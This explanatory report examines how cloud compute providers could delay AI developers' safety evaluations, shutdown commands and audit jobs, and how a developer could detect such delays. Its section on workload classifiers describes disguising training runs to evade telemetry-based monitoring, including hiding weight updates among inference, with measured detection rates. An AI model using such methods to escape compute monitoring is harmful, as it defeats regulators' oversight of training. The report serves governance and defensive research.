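# Compute providers' power to delay safety evaluations, shutdown commands and audit jobs

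## What compute providers control and which safety work depends on them

A compute provider supplies the processors, networks and data centres on which an AI developer runs its models. Developers train and run the most advanced models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent that capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how compute providers could help regulators, attributes this renting to the upfront cost of data centres and to economies of scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest providers, and all three also build or sell their own AI models.

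A developer that rents its computers also does its safety work on them, including testing models for dangerous abilities, stopping misbehaving models, and storing the records that a reviewer will later want. In principle, a provider could delay these jobs while running comparable jobs normally, which is called selective delay. Nobody appears to have published a documented case of it, but the dependence on providers that would make it possible is large and now fairly well documented.

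### Four forms of supply

How much a provider controls depends on what it sells. In a managed service, the provider runs almost everything. The developer submits a model or a job and gets results back without operating any machines. When a developer rents virtual machines (software-made slices of a physical computer that each behave like a separate computer), it installs its own programs and can log in, while the provider chooses which physical machine does the work. This is called infrastructure as a service, and it is the form Heim and colleagues mostly had in mind.

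A leased cluster is a block of machines reserved for one customer for months or years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to have something like this at Colossus, the data centres of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In the fourth form, the developer owns or leases the machines directly and puts them in someone else's building. Anthropic is moving this way as well. Under a strategy named Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the site and electricity and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. Such a landlord may have no say over which program runs when, but it can still cut the power.

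### Starting and stopping a job

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model overnight on 100 rented virtual machines. It sends a request to the provider's control plane, the systems that accept commands to start, stop and configure machines. The control plane checks who is asking and whether the request fits the account's quota (the most machines the customer may run at once). It then looks for free machines, boots them, and connects them to storage and to one another. The model loads and the tests run in the data plane, the machines and networks that do the customer's work. The results go to storage. If the control plane failed after the tests had started, they would normally continue.

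Engineers can stop a model running on rented virtual machines in two ways. They can shut down the machines through the control plane, the provider's software for managing them, or they can log in over the network and end the program themselves. The second method doesn't depend on the control plane, but it leaves the machines on and the customer still paying for them. Customers of managed services usually have no machine to log in to, so they must stop the model through the provider's software. On rented virtual machines, a new job can't start until the control plane has found somewhere to run it.

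### Three kinds of safety-critical workload

A safety-critical workload is a safety evaluation, shutdown command or audit job whose delay could cause harm or a missed deadline. The three have little in common as computing tasks.

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a decision about it, typically whether to release it. It needs many processors by a certain date. A hypothetical test suite that needs 20,000 processor-hours would take 20 hours on 1,000 processors, but 100 hours, a little over four days, on 200. With 200 processors and a decision due after two days, the developer would have less than half of the results. It could then postpone the decision, which costs money but does not harm safety, or decide on incomplete results, which is dangerous.

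A shutdown command is an instruction to stop a model's training, its answers to users or its running agents (programs in which a model takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages). The command needs almost no computing power, but it must arrive and take effect within minutes. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 180 more actions during a half-hour delay, and some of them may be impossible to undo. Because the harm can grow from the first minute, a shutdown command has no safe margin for delay like the one an evaluation has when the release date is distant.

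An audit job is a computation that lets an internal or outside reviewer check records, repeat a test or verify compliance with a rule. Repeating a test requires processors, as an evaluation does, but an audit job mainly needs complete records that the reviewer has reason to trust, showing which machines ran, when, under whose account and with what result. Delay can cause the reviewer to miss a deadline. It can also cause records to be lost, because operators commonly delete logs after a set period. Records that arrive late have also spent longer with a party that may have an interest in what they show, and a reviewer who cannot rule out changes may have to discount them even if they are accurate.

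### Four roles that also give power to delay

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles in which compute providers could help governments oversee AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. These roles rely on the provider's position between the developer and the regulator, which also lets the provider delay a developer's work at several points.

A provider acting as a securer protects models and data from theft, so it controls access to the building and the network and can close either on security grounds. A record keeper collects high-level information on how each customer uses the machines, and an audit that needs this information must wait for the provider to share it. A verifier checks customers' identities and some properties of their workloads, and a job may have to wait until a check finishes. An enforcer restricts or refuses access. Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement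 include disabling an AI system that shows uncontrollable behaviour, so a provider in that role might also stop a dangerous model when its developer could not or would not.

Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to identify certain kinds of workload, such as frontier model training. But they judged that, in 2024, a provider needed direct access to the customer's code and data to confirm that a particular evaluation had run. An auditor therefore cannot treat the provider's ordinary usage records as proof that the developer did its tests.

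### How far Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their suppliers

The fullest public account of one developer's dependence on compute providers is Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, as WGCU reported in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The figures below are from the October filing, as Tom's Hardware reported them in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

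| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud, with Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
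| Broadcom | Leased equipment with Google's chips | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |

An amendment of 2 November raised the Google figure to about $121 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic must pay the Google and Amazon minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave those two contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. Either side can leave the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

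Press totals for Anthropic's compute spending differ widely, mostly because reporters added up different things at different times. Reuters, in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, worked from a confidential draft in September that covered six partners. The October filing left the total blank. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but that figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK explained in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The best figure is Anthropic's own, from its amendment of 10 November, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026): $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

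Spending is only a rough measure of a supplier's power to delay work. A dollar spent on leased machines running Anthropic's own software gives the supplier less control than a dollar spent on a cloud service. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across four families of chips, UA.News reported, so no single supplier could delay all of it. But Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that it runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic may therefore be able to buy extra capacity for an urgent evaluation, at a high price. Until that capacity arrives, the evaluation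 has to compete with training and paying customers for the same compute, so some delays to safety work will start with the developer's own choices. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute among these uses.

Anthropic's October filing warned investors that the large cloud companies that supply it also compete with it through their own models, and that its business could suffer if they favour those products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's paraphrase. The September draft said more bluntly that Anthropic's reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It added that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, which could influence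 how they allocate compute. Anthropic's lawyers and executives thought the incentive real enough to disclose to investors. But the harm they describe is commercial, and the warning is not evidence that any supplier has favoured its own products, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed its prospectus confidentially and has postponed its listing until 2027. In September 2026, Reuters described Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, as a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI would share with the cloud company Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, from around the end of 2025, gives a much larger figure of $1.4 trillion in cloud commitments, but it includes no breakdown, so the figure is at best a sign of scale.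 OpenAI is short of capacity too. According to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, it shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work.

### Why a provider might delay safety work, and why it might not

Competition is the obvious motive for a compute provider to delay safety work. If a developer will not release a model before its evaluation is complete, a competing compute provider can delay the release by slowing the evaluation. The conflict is clearest at SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. In a passage of its registration statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, SpaceX says that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II and names the same site among those where it sells capacity to Anthropic. Whether a few days' lead would be worth the risk of discovery probably depends on how close the two models are.

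A shortage of computing capacity can delay safety work even when the provider has no wish to obstruct it. Tunguz's *what if we run out of capacity* quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying in February 2026 that capacity was the question that most worried the company. By April, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A provider short of machines has to put some job last, and a large evaluation that is requested at short notice and ends within days is an easy one to choose.

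Fear of liability could have the same effect. Testing whether a model can break into computers means letting it try on the provider's premises, and a cautious legal department may want to review the test first. An audit might also expose the provider's own security failures. Governments can add to the pressure. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits it set on military use of its models, and the two sides are still in court, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. That designation targeted the developer directly, but an official who wanted to put more pressure on a developer could turn to the companies that host its computers.

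Compute providers also have strong financial reasons not to interfere with their customers' work. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, stakes worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale. SpaceX stands to receive about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A provider caught sabotaging one customer would also alarm the others and invite breach-of-contract claims and scrutiny from competition authorities.

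These restraints work best against a long or obvious interruption. Holding up one evaluation for a day would barely change the value of any stake the provider holds, and may not reduce its rental income either if the customer owes a minimum regardless of use. The delay could also be mistaken for ordinary congestion. A provider has less reason to delay a shutdown command, because it has little to gain from a runaway model on its own machines and would often want it stopped as much as the developer does. A late shutdown is therefore more likely to result from a fault or an overloaded system than from a deliberate delay.

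## How a provider could hold up a chosen job

A developer who rents machines depends on several of the compute provider's systems to run a job and return its result. The provider could hold up the job in any of them. Ordinary faults in these systems cause much the same symptoms as a deliberate delay, many of which Amazon and Google described in their reports on outages in 2025 and 2026.

### From login to a running machine

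An engineer must first sign in, or an automated program must present a credential from the provider's identity service. A provider could refuse the login, let the credential lapse or ask for a new identity check. The customer would see an authentication error or a message that the account was under review. A fault in the identity service can produce the same authentication error. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) kept some customers from signing in for about an hour and a half, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. For almost three hours, customers also could not open or update support cases, the usual way to ask what was wrong.

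Signed-in customers send commands to the control plane through a programming interface. Delay at this point appears as timeouts, slow replies or "service unavailable" errors. In June 2025, Google Cloud rejected customers' requests around the world for up to three hours because of a faulty update to its quota rules. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a page on an outage-tracking website, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

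The provider also sets the customer's quota and decides how quickly to approve an increase. A developer that needs 1,000 processors for one weekend but has a quota of 200 can do little until the provider approves its request. A deliberately slow approval would look like an ordinary administrative delay. Providers limit how quickly customers can send commands as well as how many machines they can use. In October 2025, AWS customers received "request limit exceeded" errors because engineers had restricted incoming requests to let overloaded systems recover.

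If the control plane finds no free machines, the customer gets an error such as "insufficient capacity", or the job waits in a queue. AWS returned that error on 20 October while it had working servers. Its software could place new work only on servers with a current lease, a short-lived record that the software was managing the server, and many leases had expired. A customer therefore can't tell from the error whether the provider has no machines, has promised them to someone else, or cannot use the ones it has.

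A provider can preempt a running job, which means taking back its machines for another customer and returning the job to the queue. Providers sell some capacity cheaply on those terms. A surge in other customers' demand would interrupt an evaluation on such machines just as a deliberate choice by the provider would.

### From a running machine to a result

The provider usually chooses when to repair and update its machines. A job spread over many linked machines may stop when one of them restarts. If a provider scheduled repairs on the machines running a chosen evaluation, the developer would see a maintenance notice or a hardware failure, both of which are routine. Maintenance can also disrupt service by accident. On 18 July 2025, someone replacing hardware in a Google data centre disconnected the active network switch that served the control plane. Customers in the region had errors and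 slow responses for up to 1 hour 57 minutes, according to Google's report, which Pingoru (2025) copied.

A slow network or slow storage is harder to notice because the job doesn't stop. The model takes longer to load, each step takes longer, and the provider's dashboard still shows the job as running. On the morning of 20 October, AWS customers could start new machines, but some of the machines had no working network connection. The system that sends out network settings had fallen behind and needed about four hours to clear the backlog.

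Finally, a provider could release logs late or with a period missing. An outage can leave the same gap. After Google's June 2025 outage, a community manager with the user name matthewnichols (2025) told customers of its security products that they might have to reload data for a period of almost three hours. An auditor cannot tell from such a gap alone whether a system failed or somebody removed the records.

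### When commands fail and machines keep running

The AWS outage began with a bug in the software that updates its internal address directory. Two copies of the program were running at once. The slower copy wrote an old set of addresses over a new one, and the faster copy then deleted the old set, which left the database service DynamoDB with no address. Many other AWS systems depend on DynamoDB, including the one that manages servers. Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but by then the server-management system had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish. Launches of new machines did not fully return to normal until 1:50 p.m. on 20 October, 14 hours after the outage began.

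Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, according to AWS. An evaluation under way that night could have continued if it needed no new machines or other affected services. Stopping a model was harder because once a server's lease had expired, a rented machine on it could not change from running to stopped until the server had a new lease. AWS had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m., so some stop commands sent through the control plane could have been delayed by more than five hours. An engineer with a working login to the machine could still have ended the program directly. AWS did not say how many stop commands failed.

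Google's outage of 12 June 2025 started in the software that checks whether each request is authorised and within quota. A policy update contained blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed wherever it read the update. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within forty. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. GitLab, a software company that runs on Google Cloud, reported in its *Incident Review* that it had 2 hours 56 minutes of outages or severe degradation.

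Rented machines that were already running on Google Cloud were also unaffected. Google's managed service for running AI models, the form of supply with the fewest ways around the control plane, was the slowest to recover. It did not recover fully until about seven and a half hours after the outage began, according to Google's updates, which Pingoru reproduces.

Customers also had trouble finding out what had happened. Google's status page was down, and Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Ventrata, one of the customers, kept a public log, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which shows that it opened an incident 38 minutes after the outage began and linked its failing web orders to Google 18 minutes later. The outage hit thousands of companies worldwide at once. A delay to one customer's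 evaluation would probably take longer to recognise, because no other customers would be reporting the same problem.

Google promised to change the checking software so that requests go through when a check itself breaks. This would be an improvement for shutdown commands, because a fault in quota rules would no longer block them.

AWS also prioritised some kinds of work over others during its outage. On the morning of 20 October, its Lambda service, which runs short programs on demand, did not have enough machines. Engineers held back asynchronous requests, which customers submit and collect later, in favour of requests where someone was waiting for an immediate answer. They cleared the backlog by 2:15 p.m. The policy was sensible, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that it singled out a customer. A similar policy would often delay a safety evaluation, because evaluations run as large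 batches with no user waiting for an immediate answer.

A selective delay would be much less visible than either outage. AWS commits to publishing a report when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", such as the failure of a large share of control-plane commands. One customer's late evaluation would not qualify, so the developer would have to rely on its own records and whatever the provider chose to tell it.

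### How the form of supply changes the provider's power

A provider that runs fewer of these systems can choose less precisely which jobs to delay. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts vary.

| Control point | Managed service | Rented virtual machines | Leased cluster | Developer's machines in another company's building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and commands | Provider | Provider for starting and stopping machines, developer inside them | Mostly developer | Developer |
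| Quota and queue | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Machine maintenance | Provider | Provider | Usually provider | Depends on the contract |
| Network and storage | Provider | Provider | Usually provider | Mostly developer, except for links to the outside |
| Electricity and cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider | Building's operator |
| Usage records | Provider | Both | Both | Mostly developer |

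In a leased cluster, the developer may run its own scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next and on which machines. The provider can then see that machines are busy but may not know which of them are running an evaluation. To delay the evaluation, the provider would have to find those machines and interfere with them, and the developer's scheduler could move the job elsewhere in the cluster. Slowing the whole cluster would be easier, but the developer would notice all of its jobs slowing down.

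Control of the building still gives considerable power over the jobs running in it. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026, nine customers in the Netherlands who rented bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines without Google's virtual-machine software, lost service. A three-millisecond voltage drop disrupted the power supply, one backup power system failed, the cooling stopped, and the room reached 44°C. Servers shut down from the heat, or Google's engineers turned them off to protect them. Google depended on another company, which ran the building, to restore the power and cooling.

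A provider could also delay a chosen customer by restoring that customer's machines late after a real outage. Google began to restart the first customer's server at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time and the last one at 6:32 a.m., more than seven hours later. Some customer had to be last, and the report gives no sign that Google favoured anyone.

An electrical fault can also slow jobs, including safety evaluations, in buildings that never lose power. On 19 October 2026, a power disruption hit one of Google's sites in its London region. Work moved from there to other sites, and customers across the region then had delays and errors, according to Google Cloud.

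### How a provider could recognise safety work

To delay a particular job, a provider must be able to identify it, and customers often supply the information themselves. They name their jobs, machines and storage folders, explain why they need more quota, and describe their problems in support cases. All of this passes through the provider's systems. If a customer requests 1,000 processors to run "pre-release biology evaluations", the provider knows what the job is for without further analysis.

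A provider can learn nearly as much from the account a job runs under. If a developer's safety team has its own account, or an outside evaluator rents machines under its own name, any job in that account may be safety work. Heim and colleagues rated it "highly feasible" for a provider to cut off a particular account, because providers already do this routinely. They thought acting against a particular model was not possible in 2024 without seeing the customer's code or data. If safety jobs ran under a separate account, the provider could target them without seeing either.

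Timing and network connections are weaker clues. A burst of work that starts two weeks before an announced release and ends just before it may well be an evaluation. A job that exchanges data with a testing organisation's known internet addresses may well be one too. Usage patterns can also help, because demand from paying customers tends to rise and fall with the working day, whereas an evaluation may run the same set of questions at full speed until it finishes. None of these clues is conclusive, since a test of a new product feature could look similar.

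Providers already hold much of the relevant data. Heim and colleagues found that providers commonly record customers' internet addresses and access times, the type of machines and hours of use, the power drawn, and the traffic between machines. Some also record how busy each processor and its memory are. Seferis and Fist (2026) add in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that customers must declare the hardware they want in advance, since the provider has to reserve it. Providers do not normally inspect customers' code, data or training settings.

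Heim and colleagues think such records are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to produce answers), but not to confirm a particular evaluation. Most evaluations consist largely of inference, so a model answering 50,000 test questions can look very like the same model answering 50,000 customers in the technical records.

### What classifiers have measured

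Two experiments from 2026 support the first half of that conclusion. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine basic readings once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. The readings included power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was, and collecting them did not slow the work. A classifier learned from about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated computing such as video processing. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, identifying 98.9% of the training and mistaking 3.06% of the other work for training. It worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

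Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without using the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Using 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. Training was recognisable partly because power draw dips briefly when the chip pauses its heavy calculation to update the model's weights.

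Disguised training was harder to detect in both experiments. Rahman and Tajdari let an evader study an earlier version of the classifier and design training runs to fool it. A later version detected 43% to 87% of such runs when the trick was new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting a method that trains a small add-on to the model and hides each update among long stretches of inference. Their hardened classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule that checked for the dip in power. The four disguises they tried usually slowed real training by 28% to 69%.

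These trials were small compared with a frontier data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight. Large training runs should be easier to recognise because their scale and traffic pattern are also distinctive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near full speed, and communication between machines as signs of frontier training.

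But neither classifier tried to separate a safety evaluation from ordinary inference, which a provider would need to do to delay evaluations selectively. The nearest result is for WAVE, a system that Rahman and Tajdari describe, which told several families of inference apart with 87% to 93% accuracy using very detailed readings from inside the chip. By their account, taking those readings adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. A provider could hardly hide that from a customer. An evaluation that includes training, such as a test of whether a few hours of training can undo a model's safeguards, may stand out more from ordinary inference, but it would resemble the developer's other training.

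### Why rare jobs are hard to pick out

When safety jobs are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more ordinary jobs than safety jobs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are safety jobs, and the provider's classifier catches 95% of the safety jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 95 safety jobs and 495 other jobs. Both rates are hypothetical, and probably generous to the provider given how similar evaluations are to other inference.

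The classifier flags 95 of the safety jobs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ordinary jobs, so only 16% of the 590 flagged jobs are safety jobs. If the provider delayed every flagged job, the developer would see widespread slowness, complain about it, and perhaps claim compensation.

A provider could improve these odds by looking only at a period when evaluations are common. If the week before a release has 1,000 jobs, including all 100 safety jobs, the same classifier flags 140 jobs, and 68% of them are safety jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability for each job, so the provider could also set a stricter threshold to flag fewer jobs with more confidence. If that threshold caught only 40 of the 100 safety jobs but wrongly flagged just 10 others, 80% of the flagged jobs would be safety jobs. Missing the other 60 might not matter, since delaying a few essential tests could be enough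 to hold up a release.

If the developer puts "safety" in the name of every safety job, the provider can select all 100 without a classifier and with no false alarms. How well rarity protects these jobs therefore depends much more on how the developer names them than on how good any classifier is.

### What a developer can hide

Neutral naming is the easiest remedy. The developer gives every job a random identifier and keeps the list that links identifiers to purposes somewhere the provider cannot read it. Storage folders, quota requests and support cases need neutral names too, because one descriptive label can identify the rest. Neutral names don't hide the account, the time, the number of machines or the places the job connects to. They also create a risk for audits, because a reviewer can't match the provider's records to the tests if the developer loses the list.

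A provider can see less about individual jobs when the developer runs all its work in a shared pool, using a large block of machines rented for a long period, one account and its own scheduler. Evaluations then start and finish without any request to the provider for new machines, so their timing is less visible and the provider can't use a quota decision to stop one of them. Anthropic's single pool of capacity may already give it some of this protection, though it has not said how its evaluations reach the machines. But safety work in a shared pool competes with everything else unless the developer's scheduler gives it priority.

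An outside evaluator is harder to conceal because its network connections identify it. Testing through the ordinary customer interface would make its traffic less conspicuous, but some tests need deeper access to the model.

Confidential computing protects a job's content by having the processor encrypt its memory with keys that the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal note, summarises what the three largest providers promise, based on their own documentation. Microsoft states that it can't read unencrypted data in its confidential machines. Amazon says its staff can maintain such machines only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Google encrypts all stored customer content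 by default and also offers confidential computing.

With confidential computing, a provider should be unable to read the test questions, the model's answers or the code that runs them. It would still know which account rented the machines, for how long, and how much data went in and out, and it could measure the machines' power use. Encryption doesn't remove the extra electricity that training uses, so a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would probably still work, although they did not report testing it on a chip in confidential mode.

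Confidential computing is designed to stop a machine's owner from reading or altering a job, but the owner can still decline to start it, give it less processor time, disconnect the network or switch off the power. An AWS customer with confidential machines would have received the same "insufficient capacity" error in October 2025 as other customers. The attestation step can also cause delay. If the customer's keys are released only after a check by a service the provider runs, a fault in that service keeps the job from starting.

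The technology can make tampering detectable. A valid attestation on a job's result gives the developer good reason to think that the intended software ran. If no result comes back, the developer learns only that something went wrong, and would need statistical comparisons with similar jobs to decide whether the failure was deliberate. A model that has to stop on time needs another safeguard, such as a permission that expires.

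### Why regulators may want providers to see more

Measures that hide an evaluation from a provider could also hide a dangerous training run from a regulator. Seferis and Fist discuss "compute structuring", in which a developer splits or disguises its training to stay below a reporting threshold. The developer might run successive stages with different providers, spread one run over several accounts, or make training look like inference or a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist propose that providers verify their customers' identities, record the main technical features of each workload, and report large workloads to one another or to a central body. Neutral job names and mixed job pools would make some of these checks and reports harder.

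In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring reports of this kind. American providers would have had to report foreign customers' training of certain large models, along with each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The executive order behind the proposal was revoked in January 2025. Lu notes that the draft also depended on what a model could be used for, which a provider could hardly judge from usage figures alone.

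Lu, a legal scholar, argues that American constitutional law limits what the government can require of compute providers. Requiring them to report objective measures, such as processing power used or the length of training, is probably permissible. But forcing them to open encrypted customer data could be an unconstitutional search, and making them write decryption tools could be compelled speech. The rules Lu discusses never took effect, and courts may disagree with these arguments.

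For training runs, the conflict is limited. A regulator with a reporting threshold needs to know who used how much computing power and whether it went into training, and a developer can report this without revealing which of its thousands of inference jobs are safety tests. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers replace customers' legal names with identifiers when they share information. But because they also expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, and the customers are few as well, a competitor could often guess who was behind a very large job.

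The conflict is sharper when a regulator wants the provider to confirm that a particular evaluation took place, because the provider must then know which job to watch and could use that knowledge to delay it. Confidential computing might avoid this, since the hardware could produce a signed record of the test for the developer to send straight to the regulator. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe such proofs for providers or regulators. Seferis and Fist, relying on Heim and colleagues, write that the basic technology exists but would take two to four years to build into AI chips and the machines that hold them. In the meantime, a developer could have the provider confirm an evaluation after it has finished, when the provider can no longer delay it.

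## Telling selective delay from ordinary congestion

If an evaluation due to start at 6 p.m. starts at midnight, the provider may have held it back, or its machines may have been busy. Long waits are common on shared machines. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, followed 7,399 jobs over ten days in 2024 on a university cluster with 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that asked for one GPU and two days for jobs that asked for several. At peak times even a single-GPU job could wait for days. A company with reserved capacity should wait less than academics who share a cluster, but it still learns only how long its job waited, not how long the same job would have waited if the provider had mistaken it for another kind of job.

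Comparing the late job with the developer's other jobs doesn't show whether the delay was selective, because jobs differ in ways that change their waits. Larger jobs often wait longer. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), 25% of one group's jobs on more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 10% of its single-GPU jobs. Jobs for which users request more running time can also wait longer, because the scheduler has to find a longer gap for them. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about a fifth of requested times were within a factor of two of the job's actual running time.

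Evaluations can also wait longest because of the developer's own scheduling policy. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work in 2023 on two clusters, with 4,704 GPUs in total, that an AI developer used to build its own language models. Evaluation jobs were short and needed few GPUs, yet they waited longer than any other kind. The developer had reserved most of the machines for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and it submitted evaluations in large batches with low priority. On a rented cluster, the developer might have suspected the provider of causing the same delays.

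A fair comparison needs the same job, at the same time, on the same kind of hardware, with one recognisable feature changed.

### The paired-job test

The feature could be the job's name, the account it runs under or the internet address to which it sends its results. The name is the easiest to change. The developer submits the same job twice, once as a "safety evaluation" and once under a neutral name, and repeats this many times:

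1. Fix the program, the model, the data, the number and type of processors, the region and the requested running time. Write down in advance how many pairs to run and what result will count as a difference.
2. Submit two copies a few minutes apart, and let a random draw decide which copy gets the safety label.
3. Record when each copy was submitted, started and finished, using a clock outside the provider's systems.
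4. Repeat at different hours and on different days until the planned number is complete.
5. Compare the two groups with a permutation test, explained below.

Without the random draw, an engineer might always submit the labelled copy first, and the second copy might load faster because the model was already in nearby storage. The draw spreads such advantages over both groups. Submitting the copies at the same moment would match conditions more closely, but they might then compete for the last free machines.

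A developer can time a job by having its first and last instructions each send a short message to a server the developer runs elsewhere. The server records when each message arrives, and the developer's own computer records when it sent the original request. A long gap between request and start points to the login, quota or queue, while a long gap between start and finish points to slow machines, networks or storage. Jobs that never start must stay in the results, with the time they had waited so far, or the comparison would leave out the worst delays.

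To show outsiders that it didn't edit these records afterwards, the developer can send a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log to an independent timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the time. Anyone with the log can later check that it still matches the fingerprint. The developer should timestamp the list of random draws the same way before the jobs run, to show that it didn't choose the labels after seeing the waits.

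A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the developer runs six pairs and the labelled copy is slower in all six. If the label made no difference, the random draw could just as easily have put it on the other copy in any pair, which gives 64 equally likely arrangements. The labelled copy is slower in every pair in one arrangement and faster in every pair in another, so chance would produce a result this lopsided 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. With more pairs, a computer swaps the labels at random thousands of times and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the observed one. The test works even when waiting times are very unevenly spread.

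### How many jobs the test needs

Suppose the waits of identical jobs vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the provider adds 10 minutes on average to jobs with the safety label. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the delay (the power). If it compares the two groups as wholes, the usual formula gives

jobs in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 10² ≈ 63

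where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. At 12 jobs of each kind per day, the test takes just over five days.

Comparing the two copies in each pair is usually quicker, because a busy hour slows both and much of its effect cancels out. If their waits have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 pairs are enough, which takes less than three days.

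Small delays take far longer to detect. Detecting a 5-minute delay takes four times as many jobs as detecting a 10-minute one, about 252 in each group, or three weeks. If waits varied with a standard deviation of two hours, detecting a 10-minute delay would take about 2,260 jobs in each group and more than six months, while detecting a two-hour delay would take only about 16. A 10-minute delay may not matter for an evaluation that runs as one long job, but if it affects each of 50 jobs that run one after another, the delays add up to more than eight hours.

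These figures are approximate because queue times are skewed, with most jobs starting fairly soon and a few waiting very long. A provider could make its interference harder to detect by delaying only some of the labelled jobs. If it held up one in ten by 100 minutes, the average delay would still be 10 minutes, but the waits would vary more and the test would need about 134 jobs in each group. Before the real test, the developer should run some pairs in which both copies have neutral names. These trial runs show how much waits vary on that provider's machines and whether the method raises false alarms.

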